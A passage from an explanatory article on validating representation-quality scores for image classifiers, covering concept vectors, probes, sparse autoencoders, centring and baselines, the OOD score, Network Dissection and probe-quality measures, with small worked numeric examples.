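# Validating representation-quality scores for image classifiers without ground truth

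## What a representation-quality score claims to measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which do this through many rounds of arithmetic, with settings learned from labelled pictures. Along the way, the network produces thousands of intermediate numbers that a person can't interpret just by reading them. A representation-quality score is a single number that researchers offer as a measure of how interpretable those intermediate numbers are. To compute it, they find directions among the numbers that should stand for concepts, such as "striped", and check how well each direction matches the pictures that show the concept. They use such scores to compare networks, or methods of explaining networks. But no dataset records the correct score for any network,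 so researchers can't check a new score against a known answer.

### From a picture to a concept vector

A photograph of a zebra enters an image network as 150,528 numbers if it is resized to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. This format is common, and Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used it for every picture in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The network processes the numbers in stages called layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before into a new set. These new numbers are the layer's activations, and the element that produces each one is a unit, or neuron. (In many image networks, a unit produces a small grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture.) A picture's representation at a layer is the full set of that layer's activations for the picture.

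Researchers have studied what neurons in each layer respond to by generating images that activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) summarises the findings: neurons in the lower layers detect corners and textures, those in the middle layers detect parts such as faces and legs, and those in the higher layers respond to whole objects or scenes. The network eventually reduces the image of the zebra to a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers. The last step, called the classification head, turns that list into a category.

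A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the corner of a sheet of paper to a point on it. A list of 2,048 numbers is also an arrow, in a space that can't be drawn but has the same geometry. A concept vector is another arrow in this space, which an analyst takes to represent a single concept. If the network has a direction for "striped", the zebra's arrow should point further along it than the fire engine's. The concept-image alignment is how far an image's arrow points in the concept's direction, usually measured as a cosine or a dot product.

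In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) sorted pictures of stripes by cosine similarity to a concept vector for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the ties and suits that a CEO may wear. So the vector does capture something related to its concept, in this case clothing.

The assumption that a concept has a direction is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all concepts are, and mentions reported counterexamples to the strong version in some models. A score built on concept vectors can only register concepts that have a direction.

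### Four sources of concept vectors

The simplest source is a single unit, which is the direction along one axis of the space. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with a large set of labelled visual concepts. The units included the 256 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied classifier. Some units do look like detectors of one thing, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron that fired for two types of animal face and also for car bodies. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Units can also be polysemantic when concepts lie on perfectly separate directions, if those directions are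 at an angle to the axes, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out.

With labelled pictures, an analyst can look for a direction that represents a concept instead of relying on a single unit to represent it. Kim and colleagues collect pictures that show the concept and random pictures that don't, run both sets through the network, and train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe's weights give a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, and Kim and colleagues named this direction a concept activation vector. About 30 pictures from a search engine were enough for some of their experiments. They warned that a randomly chosen set of pictures will produce a vector just as easily.

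Other methods find directions without labels. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, trace the line from clustering the activations of image patches, through matrix factorisation, which breaks each representation into a sum of parts, to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). According to *Archetypal SAE* (2025), all of these address essentially the same task under different constraints: find a stock of vectors, called a dictionary, from which sums can rebuild any representation. An SAE is a small network that does this in two steps. Its encoder rewrites a representation *e* as a longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original, apart from a constant, as

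*e* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is a learned concept vector. Training rewards a close reconstruction and a list *z* with few active entries. The hope is that each entry then stands for one thing, where a polysemantic unit stood for several. Nobody chose the concepts in advance, however, so someone has to work out afterwards what each entry stands for. SAEs and their variants are now among the most widely used tools for extracting concepts, by the account of *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026).

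The last source is language. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained together to place a picture and its description near each other in a shared space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, trained one linear layer to predict CLIP's representation of a picture from an ordinary classifier's representation of the same picture. After that translation, CLIP's vector for the words "red food" can serve as a concept vector, without any example pictures of red food. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of mapping to put a classifier's decisions into words. However, a poor match may now result from a problem in the classifier, in CLIP or in the layer between them.

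Researchers use the word feature for whichever of these they are scoring, be it a unit, a direction or an SAE entry.

### Four things that "quality" can mean

People usually call a representation good if it supports accurate classification. Bau and colleagues showed that this is separate from interpretability. They took a 256-unit layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and rotated its space at random, so that every new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated network classifies exactly as the original does, but the number of distinct concepts matched by a unit fell by 80%. Accuracy therefore can't stand in for interpretability, at least where interpretability means that single units match concepts.

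Faithfulness is a separate property. Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation the model actually performs. They test this by reconstructing the model's outputs from the explanation with a simple linear formula and measuring the error, and they report that many visually compelling explanations do badly. A vector might identify striped images without fail even if the network doesn't use stripes to classify zebras. Kim and colleagues designed their vectors to test a related question, whether shifting the activations slightly towards "striped" increases the output for "zebra".

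Quality can also mean that a feature matches a named concept, for example by responding to pictures of stripes and not to other pictures. Many papers have measured this by a probe's accuracy, but a probe can score well without isolating the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this in *Probing the Probes* with ResNet50, a standard classifier. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected pictures without horses that the probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to detect those pictures. Although the second probes had no real examples of the concept to learn from, they scored 74% on real examples, averaged over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. They may have detected things that look like the target or things that tend to appear beside it, but in either case they had not isolated the concept. The ordinary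 probes probably rely on the same cues, because the two kinds of vector had a mean cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

Finally, a representation can be good in the sense that people can understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, write that this definition lacks mathematical rigour and that the field has not agreed on another.

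Representation-quality scores concern both how well a unit matches a concept and how well people understand it, and the two are easily confused. Bau and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with a set of labelled concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do much the same and treat the labels as a scalable substitute for human judgement. The substitution is often harmless, but it fails when a unit responds to something anyone would recognise that is missing from the label set. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives such a unit a low score. The substitution can also fail when a label is too coarse. Klotz and colleagues describe how an SAE may split "striped belly" into one entry for the stripes and another for the belly. Both entries may make sense to a person, yet neither alone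 fits the label well. A label can also fit a feature that a person reads differently. For one AlexNet unit, the automatic label was "crosswalk", where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines".

### Automatic scores as proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by how closely they involve people. An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who need it as they do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task. For example, lay volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal definition of interpretability that a computer can check.

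A score that a program computes from concept vectors and images is functionally grounded, so it is a proxy that researchers measure in place of the quantity they care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies and note that they suit immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Their main condition is that someone has already validated the proxy, for instance in a human-grounded experiment.

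Few researchers meet that condition. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability or interpretability through a keyword search. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Many of the others may have had nothing for volunteers to judge, so the percentage may exaggerate the neglect, but even several times that share would be small.

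The meanings of terms have also shifted. Klotz and colleagues call their evaluation "human-grounded" and count it an advantage that it needs no user study. Annotators labelled the images beforehand, but during the evaluation nobody looks at a feature and judges whether it makes sense. The evaluation is therefore functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme.

Some proxies are even less directly related to human understanding. Researchers often judge SAEs for images by how well they reconstruct the activations, how few entries are active at once, and how close the dictionary vectors are to perpendicular. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a large, sparse, nearly perpendicular dictionary is at most a necessary condition for human-interpretable concepts, so these properties do not guarantee that its entries mean anything to people.

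### Checking an instrument without fixed points

To validate a measure is to show that it measures what its makers claim. To validate a thermometer, one dips it into melting ice and boiling water, which have known temperatures at a given pressure, and compares the readings. The International Temperature Scale of 1990 defines fourteen such calibration points. The equivalent for a representation-quality score would be a reference target, a set of networks whose true interpretability everyone had already agreed on. No such set exists, so researchers use four substitutes.

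Without ground truth, researchers can still check a score's repeatability and run negative controls. To check repeatability, they recompute the score with a different random seed or another sample of images. For a negative control, they compute it on something known to be meaningless, such as an untrained network or shuffled labels. A score that stays high on an untrained network is not measuring anything the network learned in training. Even if a score passes both checks, it may be measuring something other than representation quality.

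In some tests, the experimenter builds the images and so knows how a feature for a given concept should respond. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of bird pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a plain or striped belly. A feature that represents a striped belly should activate only for the picture that has one. Such a test is only as convincing as the pictures are lifelike. It also doesn't show how people would interpret the feature, because the known answer covers only whether the feature matches the concept.

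Of the four substitutes, human judgement comes closest to testing the claim that a feature is understandable. Volunteers look at the pictures on which a feature responds most strongly, and either say whether they see a common theme or try to predict which other pictures belong with them. This is slow and expensive, people disagree, and the results depend on the exact task.

The remaining test is whether the score agrees with other measures. Chiaburu and colleagues found that established measures for image SAEs correlated neither with one another nor with an automated score that they had checked in a user study. Measures that don't correlate can't all be good measures of the same quantity, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which ones are bad. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because measures that share a flaw can also agree.

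## Computing a score from concept vectors and images

To compute a representation-quality score, a researcher picks a layer of the network, decides whether to merge activations from different regions of each image, and learns the concept vectors. The researcher then sets aside images for scoring, measures how closely each image's activations align with each vector, subtracts a baseline, and averages the results over images and then over concepts. Papers differ at every step, and any of these differences can change which of two networks scores higher.

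For example, suppose the chosen layer has two units. Two striped pictures have activations (6,5) and (6,4), and two plain ones have (4,5) and (4,6). The first unit is clearly higher for the striped pictures. The second is slightly lower for them on average, but with only four pictures, this difference could be due to chance.

### Layers and patches

Early layers respond to simpler things than late layers, so the best layer depends on the concept, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *Navigating Neural Space*. If a concept list is mostly textures, a network scored at its last layer may rank below one scored at a middle layer, even if the first network has better texture directions in its earlier layers.

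The layer also determines how many numbers describe an image, which by itself affects cosines. The cosine between two random vectors in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. Chiaburu and colleagues compared DINOv2, which has 384 numbers per patch in the version they used, with SigLIP, which has 768. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.051 for DINOv2 and 0.036 for SigLIP.

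A patch is one region of the picture, and most networks produce a separate list of activations for each. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of CLIP with a 7 by 7 grid, which gives 49 lists per picture. Pooling merges these lists into one, usually by taking each unit's mean or maximum. Suppose a picture has four patches, one striped with activations (12,5) and three plain with (4,5). The mean is (6,5) and the maximum is (12,5). If the stripes filled only one patch in sixteen, the mean would fall to (4.5,5), but the maximum would stay at (12,5). A network that responds strongly to small striped objects therefore does better under max-pooling, but so does one that produces a stray high number in some corner of every picture. Chiaburu and colleagues use the mean for a picture's overall representation, where the network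 doesn't supply one, and the maximum for SAE entries.

Keeping the patches separate lets researchers check whether the match occurs in the right part of the picture, but it may also lower the scores. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on patches and measured the similarity among the pictures that activate each entry. Their averages ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106. The paper that introduced this measure trained SAEs on whole-image representations and reported roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The experiments differ in other ways, so pooling may explain only part of the gap.

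A vector can also have a separate weight for each unit at each position in the grid, which makes it easy to learn that horses tend to stand in the middle of the frame. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors matched their concepts better when the probes were insensitive to the object's position.

### Learning the vectors and holding images back

The simplest way to get a concept vector from labelled pictures is to subtract one group's mean from the other's. The striped pictures have a mean of (6, 4.5) and the plain ones (4, 5.5), so the vector is (2, −1).

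A probe can give a different vector. A linear support vector machine, one common type of probe, finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. Here that boundary is the vertical line where the first unit's value is 5, so the direction perpendicular to it is (1,0). This vector gives the second unit no weight and is about 27 degrees from (2,−1).

Pahde and colleagues explain why the two methods diverge. A probe is trained to separate the groups, so it also gives weight to units unrelated to the concept if doing so cancels out noise. The difference of means is not optimised for separation. To compare the methods, the researchers made pairs of pictures with and without an added feature, such as a timestamp printed over a photograph of a skin lesion, and checked each vector against the true direction of the change. The difference of means was closer to that direction in all 13 convolutional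 layers of VGG16, an older classifier, on all three of their datasets, although the probes separated the groups better. The comparison may favour the difference of means, because the average change over a set of such pairs is itself a difference of means. The result is still a practical reason not to compare a network whose vectors come from probes with another whose vectors come from means.

Two probes of the same type may also disagree. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, another standard method. They report that different optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights, produced significantly different vectors. This happens because many boundaries fit the training pictures perfectly. With 50 pictures that showed a concept and 50 that didn't, their probes classified every training picture correctly for all 148 concepts. The probes' average accuracy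 was 81% on 200 new pictures per concept.

Perfect separation of the training images carries almost no information when a layer has more units than there are images, because a linear boundary can then nearly always separate the images into any two groups, even random ones. A score computed on the training images would therefore tend to be higher for networks with more units. Researchers avoid this by using held-out images, which weren't used to learn the vector. However, scoring on held-out images doesn't reveal whether a probe relies on features other than the concept, because those features will probably appear in both sets.

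With only four pictures there are none to spare, so the next calculations use the same pictures for learning and scoring.

### Dot products, cosines and the baseline

The dot product of a picture's activations with the concept vector multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For a striped picture with activations (6,5) and the concept vector (2,−1), it is 6 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 7. The other striped picture scores 8, and the plain ones score 3 and 2. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which depends only on the angle between them.

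Dot products grow with the size of the activations. If a plain picture had activations of (12,15) instead of (4,5), its dot product would be 9, higher than either striped picture's, even though the direction of its activations hasn't changed. Likewise, a network whose activations are all ten times larger would get dot products ten times larger. Dot products also grow with the length of the concept vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that when a probe separates its training pictures perfectly, its weights can grow without limit, so they keep only the direction. Cosines don't depend on either length, which makes them safer for comparing networks.

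Raw cosines need a baseline. In the example, they are 0.40 and 0.50 for the striped pictures and 0.21 and 0.12 for the plain ones. The plain pictures also have positive cosines with "striped" because all four arrows share a large component, their mean of (5,5), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the "striped" vector. Many real layers have a similar shared component because a common operation called ReLU replaces every negative activation with zero, which leaves all the arrows pointing in broadly the same direction. Subtracting the mean from each picture's arrow, known as centring, removes the shared component.

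| Picture | Activations | Raw cosine with (2,−1) | Activations minus (5,5) | Centred cosine with (2,−1) | Centred cosine with (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | (6,5) | 0.40 | (1,0) | 0.89 | 0 |
| Striped | (6,4) | 0.50 | (1,−1) | 0.95 | −0.71 |
| Plain | (4,5) | 0.21 | (−1,0) | −0.89 | 0 |
| Plain | (4,6) | 0.12 | (−1,1) | −0.95 | 0.71 |

The gap between the average cosines of the two groups rises from 0.28 to 1.84, close to the maximum of 2. The pictures and the vector are the same in both cases, so the entire increase comes from centring. (With the support vector machine's direction, (1,0), the centred gap would be 1.71.)

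A second network could be identical except for an extra 45 in every activation. This constant need not affect the network's decisions, because the next layer can subtract it. The raw gap falls from 0.28 to about 0.03, but the centred gap is still 1.84. Ranking by raw cosines would therefore put the second network far behind the first, even if both networks make the same decisions.

CLIP's concept vectors have a large shared component. Ozdemir and colleagues compared the vectors that CLIP produces for thousands of descriptions, such as "has feathers" and "made of metal", and found a mean cosine of 0.69 between pairs. A cosine of 0.69 between two of these concepts is therefore no sign that they're related. When they used the unmodified vectors to sort pictures into 100 categories, 80 of which were available for training, accuracy was 1.3% on those 80 and zero on the rest, as one would expect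 if every picture received the same label. The shared component may well be the cause, since it could make one label the best match for every picture.

Centring involves choices, such as which pictures to average. If the dataset contained nine plain pictures for every striped one, its mean would be near (4.2,5.4), and subtracting that would give a gap of 1.33. When Ozdemir and colleagues map where a concept appears in a picture, they instead subtract each patch's average over all concepts. Centring can also exaggerate tiny differences. A picture with activations of (5.02,4.99) is almost exactly average, but subtracting the mean leaves a vector that points exactly along (2,−1) and so has a cosine of 1.

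### What meaningless labels score

To see the effect of learning and scoring on the same pictures, suppose we relabel (6,5) and (4,6) as "striped" and the other two as "plain", so that the labels no longer correspond to anything in the pictures. The group means are now (5,5.5) and (5,4.5), so the concept vector is (0,1). Its centred cosines are 0 and 0.71 for the pictures labelled "striped", and −0.71 and 0 for the others. The gap is 0.71.

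So the chance level of this score is not zero. The reason is easiest to see with dot products. If the group means are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the vector is *v* = *m*₁ − *m*₂, and the gap between the groups' average dot products is

(*m*₁ − *m*₂) · *v* = |*v*|²,

which is the squared length of the vector. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two means coincide exactly. When *n*₁ and *n*₂ pictures fall into the groups at random, its expected value is roughly (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) times the variance of the activations, summed over all the units. Noisy layers with many units and small sets of pictures therefore produce the largest gaps by accident. Cosines complicate the formula, but the bias remains.

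Holding some pictures back from learning removes the guarantee. If the researcher learns from (6,5) as striped and (4,5) as plain, the vector is (2,0) and the mean is again (5,5). On the other two pictures, the centred gap is 1.41 with the true labels and −1.41 with the meaningless ones. Across the four ways to choose one picture from each group for learning, the gap on the remaining pair is always between 1.41 and 1.47 with the true labels, while with the meaningless labels it is −1.41 twice and 0.36 twice. Two test pictures are far too few for a real experiment, but at any size, a vector should be scored on pictures it wasn't learned from. Researchers also use shuffled labels as a negative control, to estimate the chance level directly.

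### Standardising against a dataset

Centring accounts for the average but ignores how widely cosines vary around it. In one layer a cosine 0.1 above the average may be exceptional, and in another it may be routine. Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, deal with this by expressing each cosine relative to a distribution. Their method starts from one picture and searches a collection for sets of others that share one of its concepts. For a photograph of an astronaut, one set might show explorers and another sunsets. Their relevance score measures how well a concept fits the original picture:

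relevance = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / *σ*).

*s* is the cosine between the picture and the concept's vector, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the same picture's cosines with concepts from across the dataset. Φ converts (*s* − *μ*)/*σ* into the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below it. A concept with an average cosine scores 0.5, and one two standard deviations above average scores 0.98.

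The striped picture (6,5) has a raw cosine of 0.40 with "striped". If its cosines with other concepts average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its relevance is 0.98. In another network, the same picture might have a higher raw cosine with "striped", 0.60, but a lower relevance after standardisation, 0.50, because its cosines with other concepts also average 0.60.

However, a high relevance score is easy to get. Nizan and colleagues tried an ordinary image search, which returns the pictures most similar to the original, and it scored 0.99, while their own method scored 0.92. They expected this, and the ordinary search does very badly on the separate measures they use to check that the sets differ from one another. The score is also partly circular, because their method builds each concept's vector partly from the picture that it's then compared with. And Φ shrinks real differences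 near the top of the scale, so three and four standard deviations both round to 1.00.

The choice of dataset matters as well. Unlike Nizan and colleagues, who look at one picture across many concepts, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues compared many pictures on a single concept in *Text2Concept*. They measured cosines with "indoors" for pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and from ObjectNet, whose pictures were all taken in people's homes. The ObjectNet values were significantly higher, so a living room that stands out as "indoors" against ImageNet might look ordinary against ObjectNet.

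Standardising also discards the absolute level of the cosines, so even if every concept in a network fits badly, the least bad will still score well above 0.5. The average relevance score over all pairs of pictures and concepts would be close to 0.5 for any network whose cosines have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so a comparison between networks has to use pairs that should match.

### The OOD score

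The OOD (out-of-distribution) score measures how far the vectors in a dictionary, such as an SAE's, lie from any real activations. *Archetypal SAE* defines it, for *k* concept vectors *d* and a set of activations *a*, all scaled to length 1, as

OOD = 1 − (1/*k*) Σᵢ maxⱼ (*d*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ).

In words, find the picture or patch with the highest cosine for each concept vector, average those cosines, and subtract the average from 1. A low score is good. Zero means that every vector points in exactly the same direction as some real activation. The argument for preferring low scores is that a vector far from all the data may describe a state that the network never enters, in which case it can't tell anyone much about how the network represents pictures. (Some of the prose in *Archetypal SAE* calls poor scores low, but the formula and the results table agree that lower is better.)

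That paper proposes SAEs whose concept vectors must be weighted averages of real activations, or close to it. On DINOv2, this design had an OOD score of 0.060, compared with 0.551 for the TopK SAE, a common type that keeps only the largest entries for each input. Much of the improvement probably follows from the design itself. An older method, separable matrix factorisation, picks its vectors directly from the data and so always scores zero, the best possible score. A dictionary of 2,000 randomly chosen photographs would also score zero, even though it isn't a set of concepts. A low OOD score is therefore weak evidence of quality, although a very high one is still a warning sign.

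The score also depends on centring. With raw activations, the stripe vector (2,−1) has a best cosine of 0.50, so its OOD score is 0.50. The vector from the meaningless labels, (0,1), has a better (lower) score of 0.17 because it lies closer to the direction that all the pictures share. After centring, the stripe vector scores better, with 0.05 compared with 0.29 for the vector from the meaningless labels.

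By design, the OOD score uses the activations that the dictionary learned from, so it doesn't test whether the vectors suit new pictures. Adding pictures can only raise the best cosine for each vector, so it can only lower the score. The type of SAE can also change the ranking. On a dataset of bird photographs, Chiaburu and colleagues got the lowest score from DINOv2 with a basic SAE (0.79, against 0.87 for SigLIP), but from SigLIP with a TopK SAE (0.63, against 0.65 for DINOv2). On their other two datasets, DINOv2 had the lowest score with both types. Its activations have fewer dimensions, which may have lowered its score, since close matches are easier to find in a smaller space.

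### What averages hide

The last step reduces thousands of cosines to one number. Suppose "striped" has a gap of 1.8 on 10 pictures and "sky" has a gap of 0.2 on 90. Averaging within each concept and then over the two concepts gives 1.0. Weighting every picture equally gives 0.36. A network that is good at rare concepts scores higher under the first method.

The order matters even more when a score picks out the best vector for each label. *CFM* (2026), which introduces a model for describing images through concepts, uses both orders. It measures the overlap between the region where a concept vector is active and the region a person has labelled, dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. One of its measures finds the best vector for each label in each picture and then averages their overlaps. The other averages each vector's overlap across pictures and then finds the best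 vector for each label. If one vector overlaps the stripes by 0.9 in the first picture and 0.1 in the second, and another vector does the reverse, the first measure gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.5, because only the second requires the same vector to represent "striped" in both pictures.

Uniform and mixed quality can also produce the same average. Ten concepts that all score 0.26 have the same mean as two that score 0.9 and eight that score 0.1. Moayeri and colleagues used cosines to detect 28 attributes in a set of labelled pictures and reported an overall AUROC of 0.8. This is the chance that a picture with the attribute gets a higher cosine than a picture without it, so guessing would give 0.5. They also helpfully reported that 72% of the attributes reached 0.75, so about eight of the 28 fell below that level.

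With a learned dictionary, the researcher must also decide which entries to include. Some never activate on any image, and the average score depends on whether the researcher counts them as zero or excludes them. Chiaburu and colleagues computed their automated interpretability score for about 200 selected entries in dictionaries of 12,288. That is reasonable given the resources scoring requires, but the average covers fewer than 2% of the entries.

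Duplicates distort the average in a different way. A dictionary with one good stripe vector and one poor vector has a mediocre average, and adding eight copies of the stripe vector makes the average excellent without adding a concept. *Archetypal SAE* checks for duplicates with coherence, the highest absolute cosine similarity between any two vectors in the dictionary. The design with the excellent OOD score of 0.060 has a coherence of 0.973, so at least two of its vectors are nearly identical, while the TopK SAE has a coherence of 0.728. But coherence reflects only the most similar pair, so it would be the same for one duplicate among 2,000 vectors as for a thousand.

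Missing concepts are the hardest to notice, because an average over the vectors that a method found leaves them out. A network with a perfect "striped" direction and nothing for "spotted" gets a perfect score if "striped" is the only concept on the list. To account for missing concepts, a score can start from a list of concepts that the network ought to have and use the best vector for each. *Archetypal SAE* uses the classifier's own categories as its list. For each category, it takes the direction that the last layer uses to recognise it, finds the dictionary vector with the highest cosine similarity to that direction, and averages these similarities over categories. A category without a good match lowers the score, and duplicate vectors don't raise it. On ConvNeXt, another image classifier, the TopK SAE stayed at about 0.17 whether its dictionary had 512 vectors or 32,000, while one version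 of the archetypal design rose from 0.12 to 0.56. However, because the score uses only the best match for each category, adding meaningless vectors to the dictionary doesn't lower it.

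## The main published scores and what each one rewards

Published scores deal with the lack of ground truth in one of two ways. Some compare a feature's responses with labels that people have attached to pictures, so they depend on what people have labelled. Others use a judge model, a separate pretrained network that measures how similar two pictures are, on the assumption that the pictures that activate a good feature should resemble one another. These scores depend on how the judge model measures similarity.

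### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues score single units with Network Dissection. The method needs images with labelled regions, so they merged several collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but textures and scenes have one label per image.

For each picture, a unit produces a grid of activations. Bau and colleagues set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all grid positions in the dataset. They enlarge each grid to the size of its picture and keep the pixels above the threshold. For each concept, they then measure how much these pixels overlap with the pixels that people labelled. As in *CFM*, the measure is intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area covered, but they add up both areas over the whole dataset before dividing.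 A unit is a detector for the concept with which it has the highest IoU, provided that IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten detectors for "sky" add only one to the score.

Suppose the dataset has a million pixels, of which 20,000 are striped, and the activation threshold keeps 5,000 pixels for the unit. If 3,000 of those are striped, the union contains 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, and the IoU is 3,000/22,000, or 0.14. The unit easily qualifies as a stripe detector, and it would still qualify if only 1,000 of its 5,000 pixels were striped, because 1,000/24,000 is 0.042. A polysemantic unit can therefore pass while 80% of its strongest responses fall on other things. A unit that fired at random would include about 100 striped pixels, for an IoU of 0.004, so the IoU threshold is low but well above chance. Bau and colleagues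 report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Keeping exactly 0.5% of positions also limits which concepts can pass. If a concept covers an eighth of all pixels, a unit that fires only on that concept gets an IoU of 0.005/0.125, or 0.04, which is not enough. A perfect detector of something very common, such as "sky" in a set of landscapes, could therefore go uncounted. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass either, because the unit fires on a much larger area. The exact limits vary, since Bau and colleagues score each concept only on pictures with labels of the same type.

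Bau and colleagues tested their automatic labels with paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed with a human-written description. Workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, compared with 37% and 82% in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the low acceptance of automatic labels in the first layer to having few labels for simple colours and textures. As further evidence, they found almost no colour detectors in a network that was trained to add colour to grey photographs and never receives colour as an input.

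Network Dissection's detector count also depends on layer width and batch normalisation. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, many more concepts had a detector, although classification accuracy was half a percentage point lower. The score therefore favours wide layers, at least up to a point, since 1,024 and 2,048 units brought no significant further increase. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it trains. If so, the concepts may still have their own directions, which Network Dissection misses because it examines only single units.

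### Measures for probes

Probes can find directions that no single unit matches, but their accuracy doesn't reliably show what they have found. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built probes that reached 74% accuracy without any real examples of the concept, and they propose three measures that should detect such probes.

The first score, hard accuracy, is the probe's accuracy after the background of each test picture is replaced with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept. A probe that recognises horses by their pasture should fail when the horse is on a beach. With 50 training pictures of each kind, ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Vectors trained to respond inside the object's labelled outline started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%.

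The drop for ordinary probes is large enough to suggest that they rely heavily on backgrounds. However, a horse pasted into a kitchen is also an unusual picture, so some of the lost accuracy could come from unusual activations in the classifier. Hard accuracy also can't detect a probe that relies on the wrong property of the object. For example, a vector for "brown fur" would still work on most horses, whatever the background.

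The segmentation score is the fraction of a vector's positive response that falls inside the object's outline. The picture from the previous section has one striped patch, (12,5), and three plain patches, (4,5). With the concept vector (2,−1), the striped patch contributes 2 × 12 − 5 = 19 and each plain patch contributes 3, so the score is 19/28, or 0.68. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also spread the probe's threshold evenly over the patches. If that subtracts 5 from each patch's response, the plain patches become negative and no longer count, and the score rises to 1. Two probes with the same direction but different thresholds can therefore have different scores.

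Ordinary probes scored 0.16 on this measure and the vectors trained on outlines scored 0.23. These scores are not very informative unless we know the size of the objects, because a response spread evenly over the picture gets a score equal to the object's share of the area. A score of 0.16 would be poor for a building that fills the frame and good for a distant boat. Vectors trained to match outlines would also be expected to do best on a test of matching outlines. For "car", the researchers found that these vectors responded to shiny metal, while ordinary probes responded to wheels and stretches of road. Shiny metal scores well because it is inside the outline, but wheels are arguably a better sign of a car.

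The last measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether a vector ignores changes that leave the concept in place. The researchers flip the picture, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background, and record the change in activations, Δ*z*. For a concept vector *v* of length 1, the score is

*R* = 1 − average of |*v* · Δ*z*| / |Δ*z*|.

The robustness score is 1 if the activations never change along the concept's direction. Ordinary probes scored between 0.94, for new backgrounds, and 0.99, for flipped pictures. For a standard 224 by 224 picture, the layer has about 100,000 activations, and in a space that large the average absolute cosine between a random vector and any fixed one is about 0.0025. A random direction would therefore score about 0.997, higher than the ordinary probes on all four changes. High robustness is informative only for a vector already shown to detect the concept.

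Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues support their measures mainly by showing that they agree with visualisations. For example, they generated images that strongly activate each vector, and the images for ordinary probes contained more water around boats and more grass around horses than those for vectors trained on outlines. This is reasonable support for using hard accuracy and the segmentation score as warnings that a vector may be responding to backgrounds.

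### Scoring the concepts behind a prediction

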